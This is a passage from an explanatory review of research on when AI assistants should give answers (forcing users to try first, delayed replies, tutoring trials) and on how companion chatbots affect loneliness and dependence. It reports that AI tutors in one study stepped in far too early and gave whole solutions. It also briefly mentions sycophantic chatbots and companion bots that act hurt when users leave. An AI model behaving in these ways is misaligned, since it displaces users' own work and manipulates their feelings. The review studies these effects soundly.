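| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding back the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent. But when the AI was wrong, people without it still did far better than either group that had it. Holding back the suggestion made no detectable difference to accuracy across all questions.

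The averages suggest why. If *a* is the share of correct choices when the AI was right and people saw its suggestion at once, and *b* is the same share when the suggestion came later, then:

0.56 = 0.75*a* + 0.25 × 0.08, so *a* ≈ 0.72

0.57 = 0.75*b* + 0.25 × 0.27, so *b* ≈ 0.67

People who had to wait or decide first apparently rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the questions where the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 on the more common questions where it was right. If those rates held elsewhere, holding back the answer would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, and people would probably treat a more reliable AI differently. It also counts all errors equally, though in medicine catching one bad suggestion could matter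 more than wrongly doubting many good ones.

The three designs did not differ reliably. Each condition had so few people that the experiment could have missed a real difference, so it doesn't establish that a pause works as well as deciding first. The message in the *wait* condition was also untrue, since the simulated AI had nothing to process. Nobody knows whether people would think harder or just get annoyed if they were told the pause was for their benefit.

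### Whether people dislike being made to think

This experiment provides weaker evidence than its summary and frequent citations suggest for a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 when suggestions came at once and 3.62 when they came later. Trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex.

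The evidence for the trade-off is mainly a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did better if they trusted and liked it less. Forcing may have caused both, or people who distrusted the AI from the start may have checked it more carefully.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked how much each person enjoyed hard thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who benefited most also liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the others had no clear preference. A designer who relies on satisfaction scores could therefore remove the feature for the people it helps.

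### Whether a pause alone can be enough

The best evidence for an unprompted pause comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). In online and in-person studies, people made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. When the advice came more slowly, they followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less. They got better at telling good advice from bad, which is better than a general rise or fall in trust. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

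In Efendić's experiments, by contrast, people relied less on algorithmic forecasts that came slowly. One explanation is that Park's participants had to make their own estimate, which gave them something to think about during the wait. Efendić's participants, imagining themselves as sales officers, only read that a forecast had arrived after a long pause. Tan's participants could have thought about their slogans and emails, but they had asked the chatbot to do that for them.

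If this explanation is right, a pause helps mostly when people have a judgement to make and can start on it without the AI. It would help a radiologist reading a scan more than someone who has asked a chatbot to explain a tax form. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, which would require giving everyone the same pause and varying only whether they had something to work on during it.

### Asking questions after the answer has appeared

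A designer can also show the answer but make people examine it before accepting it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI-assisted writing, which has no single right answer. Their 214 participants did five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. In each task, an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans.

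After reading the draft, one group just clicked "Proceed". Another had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A third group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises. Everyone then gave feedback on the AI's work.

The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and the group that imagined a failed step missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was reliable, so neither exercise clearly beat clicking "Proceed". People who did both exercises found them the most helpful but caught no more errors than the other groups.

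In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback to less than half those of the "Proceed" group. Tasks with planted errors also came out easier than those without. Both results reverse the raw figures, which would happen if the statistical model had counted wrong answers as right ones. In that case, looking for assumptions helped a good deal. That is only a guess, and until someone checks it, the experiment is weak evidence for or against such questions.

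The timing may also have limited the benefit. Participants had already read the AI's draft and judged how ready it was, so the draft may have shaped how they saw the task. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

### Difficulties that help people learn

So far, success has meant a better decision on the task at hand. A student also wants to be able to do the next task without help, and that can justify a worse result now. The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make practice harder, and may lower performance at the time, but help people remember more later and apply it to new problems. One example is testing yourself instead of rereading your notes.

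A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it and doing so exercises the skill they want to learn. Trying to remember a formula can do this, but waiting twenty seconds for a reply doesn't. The choice between helping and holding back is known as the "assistance dilemma", because helping too early replaces the student's thinking and helping too late leaves the student stuck.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school trial on this question. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with only their textbooks and notes, a second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT,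 and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints that drew on teachers' input.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but students who used it did not gain an advantage on the exam comparable to their advantage in practice. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning in both AI groups.

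In the trial, GPT Tutor withheld full answers but also had the teachers' input, so the difference between the two groups can't be attributed to withholding them alone. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) discusses the trial alongside one by Kestin and colleagues, in which physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an earlier experiment with 274 people in which maths scores rose by 17 percent with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85 percent with no help, so leaving people to struggle alone is not a good policy either.

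Data from ordinary use suggest that the problem extends beyond one school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the analysis relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students work under supervision.

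### When help should arrive

Most trials of AI tutors vary the kind of help students get. For example, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial that compared prewritten hints with live tutoring. Fewer trials give all students the same help and vary only when they get it.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) summarise two experiments in which some people worked on a task before getting help from AI. In a maths experiment by Kumar and colleagues, explanations from a language model helped test scores most when students had first tried the problem themselves. In a creative writing experiment by Qin and colleagues, people had more original ideas when the AI was available only in the second half of the session than when they had it throughout.

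Zhi and colleagues then varied when people could use a chatbot in a task closer to office work. The 393 participants played city council members responding to a company that had polluted the water supply and was offering money in return for an end to lawsuits. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision to accept or refuse, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, citing documents and judging how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors.

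| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot first spent as long with it, and as long without it, as people who had it last. Given 30 minutes, those who started without it tended to write better essays, although no two groups differed reliably. Given 10 minutes, those who got it late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start, and more than a third of the late group said they hadn't been able to make good use of it. This reversal between the two time limits is well supported statistically.

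A possible reason is that early answers narrowed people's thinking. People who began alone came up with about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them when they had three times as long to work. People who began with the chatbot added almost none, even when they lost access to it after ten minutes and had twenty left to work.

Late access made the essays less one-sided, but it did not raise essay scores above those of people with no AI. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added points in its favour after consulting the chatbot. This is a good use for a late answer because the user already has a position, and the AI can show what that position leaves out.

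Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups. In a survey in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 49 percent of students said that it makes a "big difference" whether they consult AI before, during or after group work. Zhi's result suggests that students may not be able to tell which timing works best for them.

A student's attempt also gives the tutor information for deciding how to help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models follow a simulated student's reasoning as it unfolded and decide when to step in. The models stepped in on 90 percent of problems, on average after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning. One of them, GPT-5.2, interrupted on 98 percent of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Human tutors watching some of the same attempts stepped in later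 and less often, and they tended to give hints where the models gave whole solutions.

When the models saw the finished attempt and learned whether it was right, they almost never interfered with a correct one. Their help also fixed more mistakes and caused fewer. The "student" was a small language model, so the results can't show how much a person would learn, but they suggest that an AI tutor makes better decisions about helping once it has seen what the student can do.

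### How much time a quick answer saves

One objection to asking users for an attempt first is that it wastes their time. How much it wastes depends on how much time the AI would have saved, which people tend to overestimate. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, finding spelling errors or summarising an article. One group of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group of 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o.

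Tasks took about as long with AI as without it, although people had expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task. Tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than people had predicted, while predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average. The AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but only three of the 24 tasks became reliably faster. A logic problem that people expected to finish more than two minutes sooner with AI took them almost two minutes longer, partly because the chatbot's answer was hard to follow.

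The model took an average of only 2.9 seconds to write its reply. Users spent the rest of the time writing the prompt and reading and using the answer, so a faster model would have made almost no difference. A newer model might well give clearer answers than GPT-4o, and AI can save a great deal of time on longer tasks, which the experiment did not include.

The AI did make the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. If so, users asked to "try it first" will expect to lose a minute or more, even on tasks where the AI would have saved no time. People who dislike thinking expected the largest savings, so they may be especially reluctant to try first. But saving effort is a benefit, and someone tired after work may reasonably want it even if the AI saves no time.

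### One question with three timings

Suppose a fourteen-year-old has to find the original price of a jacket that costs £80 after a 20 percent discount. The student types the homework question into a chatbot.

Within three seconds, the chatbot explains that £80 is 80 percent of the original price, divides 80 by 0.8 and gets £100. The explanation is correct, and the student follows each step, copies down £100 and goes on to the next question. They may now believe they can solve such problems, though they have only recognised that a solution makes sense.

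If the assistant waits 20 seconds before answering, the student looks at a blinking cursor or their phone and then sees the same text. They might rate the answer as slightly more thoughtful, as Tan's participants did. A few students would use the time to try the sum, but most have no reason to, because the answer will arrive anyway.

*Answered after an attempt.* The chatbot asks what the student thinks the price was and how they got there. The student adds 20 percent of £80 and writes £96. The chatbot can now see that the student took the percentage of the wrong price. It asks the student to check by taking 20 percent off £96. That gives £76.80, which is too low, so the student realises that the discount must apply to the original price and works out £100. The chatbot then offers a phone that costs £150 after 25 percent off, and gives no help unless the student gets stuck.

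The last version might take three or four minutes, while the first might take less than one. Nobody has run this exact comparison. Based on the trials above, the student would likely learn more by making the attempt, but how much more is unknown. The student would also probably finish fewer problems in an evening. A teacher could check whether the extra minutes were worth it by setting a similar problem a week later without the chatbot.

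A student who doesn't know how to begin needs a different response. The chatbot should treat "I don't know where to start" as an attempt and give a small hint, such as asking which price the shop took the 20 percent off. After two or three unsuccessful tries, it should show the full solution and then set a fresh problem, because difficulty that the student can't overcome stops helping them learn.

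### Where holding back costs too much

In an emergency, the answer should come first. Someone whose child has swallowed bleach immediately needs instructions and the number for emergency services or poison control. The same applies to less serious but urgent questions, such as one from a traveller with four minutes to change trains. Zhi's 10-minute condition was a milder case of time pressure, and late help there was worse than none. A system often can't tell how urgent a question is, so any request that the user try first needs to come with an obvious way to skip it.

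Holding back the answer is also a poor fit for routine lookups. Users gain little from guessing a postcode before seeing it, or the boiling point of ethanol, unless they are studying for a chemistry test. The right treatment can therefore depend on why the user is asking, and usually only the user knows that reason. This is a strong argument for letting users turn on a study mode themselves.

Requiring users to attempt an answer first can also create accessibility problems. Typing out an attempt takes much longer for a person who uses a switch or an on-screen keyboard, and it may be exhausting for someone with dyslexia or chronic fatigue. Designers can reduce the burden by accepting speech or a choice between options. Some people use a chatbot because it does a step that they can't do, and for them designers should drop the requirement altogether.

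Finally, people often want the result without learning the skill. An accountant who asks for a spreadsheet formula may be happy never to write one. Forcing makes sense here only if it catches enough errors, and the rough estimate from the meal experiment suggests that it catches too few when the AI is usually right. Buçinca and colleagues propose using it only in the small share of cases where it would probably improve the decision, such as when the AI is uncertain. Park and colleagues suggest slowing down an algorithm that advises on parole but not a word processor. Both proposals are reasonable, though the first needs an AI that can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

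### How people get round it

Users can most easily get around a request for an attempt by entering a worthless one. Students can type "idk" or a random number, and someone in Buçinca's *update* condition could have picked any ingredient just to reveal the suggestion. Some people will do this if the system accepts anything, but a system that judges attempts strictly will sometimes reject honest ones, which is worse. A reasonable compromise is to accept every attempt but fit the help to it, so that a real try gets a more useful reply than a random number does.

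Users can also get answers from another tool. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, told 54 paid participants not to use outside AI tools and excluded seven who did. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* notes that students can already get generated text from other products. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solving fractions could type "answer?" and get the solution. A student with a general chatbot open in another tab can do the same, however carefully the school has designed its own tutor.

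Holding back answers probably works less well in a real product than in short experiments, where researchers can lock the chatbot and exclude people who cheat. Schools can come closest to those conditions during supervised lessons. At home, students can leave a tutor for a faster source of answers, so a visible "show me the solution" button may do less harm than a rule that sends them to another app. The button also lets the designer count how often people skip the attempt. If nearly everyone does, the feature isn't making them think.

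## Judging what constant availability does to people who seek company or support

A student usually talks to a chatbot to get something else done, so a designer can have it ask for an attempt before giving the answer. Someone who is lonely or upset often wants the conversation itself, and holding part of it back would serve no purpose. The designer can still decide when the chatbot is available and how long a conversation can last.

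Researchers have tracked people who use chatbots for company over periods of up to a year, and have run several trials lasting three to five weeks. The trials varied what the chatbot said, whether it spoke or wrote, or whether people had to use one. None of the studies below compared a chatbot that answers at any hour with the same chatbot on restricted hours, so any claim about the effect of constant availability is an inference from studies of other things.

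### What people gain from it

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults how they used AI before starting a trial, as described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. Most used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, so the question of how constant availability affects people isn't limited to companion apps.

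A short conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. People felt less lonely after the chatbot sessions, and also after chats in a week-long study of daily use. In the 15-minute experiment, the researchers kept people on a waiting screen for 10 to 20 seconds before the chatbot appeared, to match the wait for a human partner, so the relief evidently doesn't depend on the conversation starting at once.

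A chatbot can only help someone at night if it is available then. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users of an AI boyfriend on Soul, a Chinese social app, and Lai also kept a diary of conversations with it. One woman said that when she messaged at 2 a.m. "he replies instantly", and that in that moment she felt her emotions were acknowledged. Another, whose mother had died by suicide, kept bringing her grief to the chatbot when the people around her could no longer keep supporting her.

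For people who fear being judged, the main attraction may be privacy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Others pointed out that parents may be unavailable, friends may not know what to say, and professional help takes time to arrange.

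These benefits depend on different kinds of availability. The woman writing at 2 a.m. needs the chatbot to be available at that hour, and the one who is grieving needs to be able to keep talking to it for months. The teenager trying out pronouns would probably do just as well with a chatbot that was available only for two hours after school. Restricting access at night would therefore remove some of the benefits and barely affect others.

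It also matters what company people would otherwise have had. Lai's diary describes a voice chat with a random human user of Soul, who asked whether the researcher was a pig for sleeping so long. Lai wrote that the AI boyfriend wasn't very clever but was at least respectful.

### Five ways it could lead to dependence

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot to regulate one's feelings, and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Constant availability could contribute to this dependence in several ways, which call for different remedies.

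Constant availability means that starting a conversation takes almost no effort. Many worries aren't worth waking a friend for at 3 a.m., and some of them are gone by morning. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note that a chatbot is there around the clock at little or no cost, and that users needn't worry about annoying it. People may then bring it worries they would once have handled alone. That could weaken their ability to cope, but it could also help those who never asked for support because asking was too hard.

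Quick relief also rewards people for coming back. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement because a behaviour becomes more likely when it removes something unpleasant. A person feels anxious, writes to the chatbot and feels better within minutes, so the next time they write a little sooner. Immediate rewards generally build habits faster than delayed ones, but what matters is probably whether relief comes in five minutes or the next day, so adding ten seconds to each reply would hardly make a difference.

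Third, people may get used to support they don't have to return. In a post that Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase, a user calls the chatbot a therapist, friend, partner and listener who never wants anything in return. Friends need support as well, which limits how much anyone can ask of them and gives both sides practice in caring for someone. Limiting the chatbot's hours wouldn't change this, because users still wouldn't have to give anything back while it was available.

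The relationship can take some work. Lai and Cheon found that users had to remind the AI boyfriend of earlier conversations, rephrase messages to get past content filters and keep lowering their expectations. Some companion chatbots also act hurt when the user wants to leave, a design that later sections discuss.

The fourth concern is that time with a chatbot has to come from something else. Losing an hour of television probably does little harm, but losing an hour of sleep or time with friends may do more. The writer of one post in Namvarpour's collection had been using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A limit on daily use would address this directly if people spent the recovered time on what they had given up.

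Finally, a chatbot that always answers at once might make friends seem slow. None of these studies measured how quickly people expected their friends to reply before and after they started using a chatbot, and the evidence is about broader expectations. One of the Soul users told Lai and Cheon that she might rather not date at all if she couldn't find someone like the AI boyfriend. A Reddit user wrote that the chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet the user's expectations.

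In the Soul interviews, several women disliked how quickly the AI boyfriend became intimate. He called one of them "baby" from the start, when she had expected them to get closer slowly. Lai and Cheon conclude that removing the "wait time" from a relationship hollows it out, but the wait in this case was the weeks before a pet name, not the seconds before a reply. Slowing the chatbot's replies would not fix the problem if it still said "baby" in its first message.

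### How far to trust users' own accounts

Online posts are good evidence that an experience happens, but not of how often. Namvarpour and colleagues searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to subjects such as attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to pick out posts that were probably by 13- to 17-year-olds. Of the final 3,930 posts, 1,730 (44 percent) described problems such as guilt, trouble at school or loss of control. Because the search targeted posts about problems, this figure doesn't measure the share of teenage users who have them.

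*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports similar accounts from young users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. They described compulsive use and distress that disrupted their daily lives and relationships. These accounts also can't show what caused the trouble. Someone who writes that they gave up their friends for a chatbot may be right, or may have turned to it after the friendships faded.

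### The comparison with slot machines

Critics often compare chatbots with slot machines. The comparison draws on the work of the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, who studied how the pattern of rewards affects behaviour. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains, a variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of responses. After the rewards stop, behaviour learned this way lasts longer than behaviour learned on a fixed schedule. Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, so the next win may take two pulls or two hundred.

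Constant availability makes a chatbot less like a slot machine, which rewards players unpredictably. If the reply is the reward, a chatbot that answers every message rewards the user every time, which is a fixed schedule and the most predictable one possible.

The analogy works better if the reward is a particularly good reply. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can bring a dull answer one time and a moving one the next. If one reply in five, at random, is especially moving, a user needs five messages on average to get one, but sometimes only one and sometimes a dozen. This is a variable-ratio schedule, and it comes entirely from variation in content. To test whether it matters, researchers would have to keep the chatbot equally available to everyone and vary how much the quality of its replies fluctuates. None of the trials below did this.

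In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They cite earlier work that lists unpredictable replies, agreeable replies, notifications and the immediate display of text as features that may encourage addiction. Their own main explanation, which they call the "AI Genie", is that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort, almost the opposite of getting unpredictable replies. They distinguish people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion and people who can't stop asking questions. The third group suggests that people can become dependent on a chatbot without pretending to have a relationship with it.

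The slot-machine argument is a weak case against constant availability, but that doesn't show constant availability is safe. Predictable rewards can also be habit-forming. A cigarette delivers nicotine every time, and people still find it hard to quit smoking.

A chatbot that was randomly slow or unavailable would reward its users less predictably, making it more like a slot machine. If the findings on reward schedules carry over to chatbots, which is uncertain, fixed closing hours would be a safer way to restrict access than erratic ones.

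### Trials that assigned people to chat

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing three word games from the New York Times. The 155 people who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

The groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one week, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company or someone to talk to (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap remained after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the study. This wish is hard to interpret, because it could lead people to call a friend or could mean that the chatbot had left them wanting something it didn't provide.

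With about 78 people in each group, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. The participants also had not sought a companion, and using one for ten minutes a day is very different from the nightly use that worries critics.

In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using the chatbot, while 62 percent of those from the other group said they had kept playing the games. This fits poorly with the idea that unlimited access is what forms a habit, because each of the three games offers only one new puzzle a day, while people could use the chatbot as much as they liked. But the activities differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the effect of rationing. Six of the 65 Replika users who replied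 were also still using it, so the result doesn't rule out that a small minority finds it hard to stop.

Another trial came closer to varying the amount of use. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also said they liked spending time with other people, and this preference grew over the five weeks.

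### Assigned minutes and chosen minutes

In the trial that people cite most often for the dangers of heavy use, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

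On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. In the finding that made the news, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

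Random assignment can't support that finding, because participants chose their own extra minutes. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he will probably be lonelier by the end of the month, and he may well talk to ChatGPT more. The data would show heavy use and increased loneliness, and adjusting for how he felt on the first day wouldn't help, because the breakup came later. The extra conversations might have made him lonelier or kept him from feeling even worse.

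Participants also used the chatbot only briefly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the assigned minimum. The heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. A trial like this provides very little evidence about someone who spends three hours a night with an AI companion.

The voices changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. At equal daily minutes, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though these advantages faded among heavy users. However, matching people on minutes no longer compares the groups that random assignment created, because someone who talks to a plain text interface for ten minutes may differ from someone who talks to an expressive voice for that long.

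### Changing the chatbot's manner

Two larger trials kept the schedule the same for all chatbot users and varied how the chatbot behaved. Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 participants talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted some of it. The five resulting versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, talked about its feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would. They also randomly assigned participants to emotional or political topics.

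The versions that sought a relationship were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the same period, people felt increasingly sad when the week's conversations ended, especially with the warmer versions. Most of that increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The warmer versions also left people more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points.

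Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", a pattern known from addiction in which people seek out an experience more while enjoying it less. They classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more and liking it less over the month. That number means little by itself, because sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell will put some in each of the four groups by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, it was one extra person for every 11.

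Using a warm version of the chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health, and an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, a difference few people would notice. The topic also affected reliance on the chatbot about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. Reliance here includes things like wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions.

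All of these comparisons are between people with equal access. In a second trial, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and surveyed them a month later. The chatbot's manner had made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship, which suggests that the effect requires repeated conversations. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so people in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

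Repetition may not require frequent access, either. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, participants had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. Already having a companion probably made this easier, but the result suggests that strictly rationing access would not necessarily stop someone from coming to see a chatbot as a companion.

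The other trial tested flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks, each with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

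In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot made participants expect that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

This trial is the best experimental evidence that chatbots can change what people expect of each other. Its neutral chatbot was just as available as the agreeable one, so the result is not evidence against constant availability, although it is often taken that way. A company that wants to avoid this effect has reason to make its chatbot less flattering, but the trial doesn't support shutting it off at night.

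### A year on Character.AI

A four-week trial wouldn't detect problems that take months to develop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult US users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The rest tended to keep their earlier habits, and those who had used the service most intensively at the start were more likely to be confiding in it a year later.

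Heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being at the end only indirectly. People who used the service heavily at first tended to be heavy users later, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. The size of this indirect link was −0.03, so someone with one standard deviation more use at the start would score 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route. That is a drop from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile.

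Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower well-being mainly to less time with other people in person. Their figures support only part of that. For intensity of use at the second survey, the calculation is:

link through time with people: −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

link that remains: −0.06

share through time with people: 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.06) ≈ 29%

They presumably treat the remaining link as absent because it was not statistically significant. But it is more than twice as large as the part they explain, and a study of 439 people can't show that it is zero.

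The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have started using the chatbot more. An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, by many of the same researchers, makes the second explanation plausible. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that users with fewer close contacts were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship.

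Another problem is that 63 percent of the original sample dropped out. Many had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. But people who used Character.AI most intensively were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The researchers corrected for this statistically, though the correction can only account for differences they measured or modelled.

The studies differ in who decided how much people would chat, and this limits what each can show about the amount of use:

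| Study | Use the researchers assigned | Use people chose | What it can show about more use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes a day of Replika or word games | Extra minutes, and whether to continue afterwards | The effect of a small daily amount on people who hadn't sought it |
| Fang and colleagues | Five minutes a day for everyone | All further minutes | Only that heavy use and loneliness go together |
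| Kirk and colleagues | Five to ten minutes each weekday | Very little | A hint, from a separate trial with one conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A conversation every other day, or no chatbot | Very little | Little, since the main comparisons are between chatbots |
| Zhang and colleagues, year-long survey | None | All of it | Only that heavy use and lower well-being go together |
| Lai and Cheon | None | All of it | What regular users say it does for them |
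| Namvarpour and colleagues | None | All of it | What some probable teenagers say it did to them |

Where researchers assigned a modest amount of use, they found little or no harm on average. In the ChatGPT trial and the year-long survey, where people chose how much to chat, heavier users were worse off. Heavy use may be harmful even if modest use isn't, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy people chat more. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from these trials because nobody was assigned to heavy use, and assigning it would be hard to justify. They could ethically test the question by offering a limit to some people who already use a chatbot heavily.

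### Telling heavy use from dependence

Time spent is a poor measure of harm. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, people who used the service more heavily had higher well-being overall, while those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used it a lot. A company that flags everyone who spends more than two hours a day on its service would flag many people who are writing stories and enjoying themselves.

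Psychologists who study behavioural addiction look for other signs. Shen and colleagues list six from the work of Mark Griffiths: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, it changes their mood, they need more of it for the same effect, they feel bad without it, it conflicts with the rest of their life, and they return to it after trying to stop. A single sign is weak evidence of addiction, since most people listen to music to change their mood. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful idea, because there is little evidence that users suffer serious impairment.

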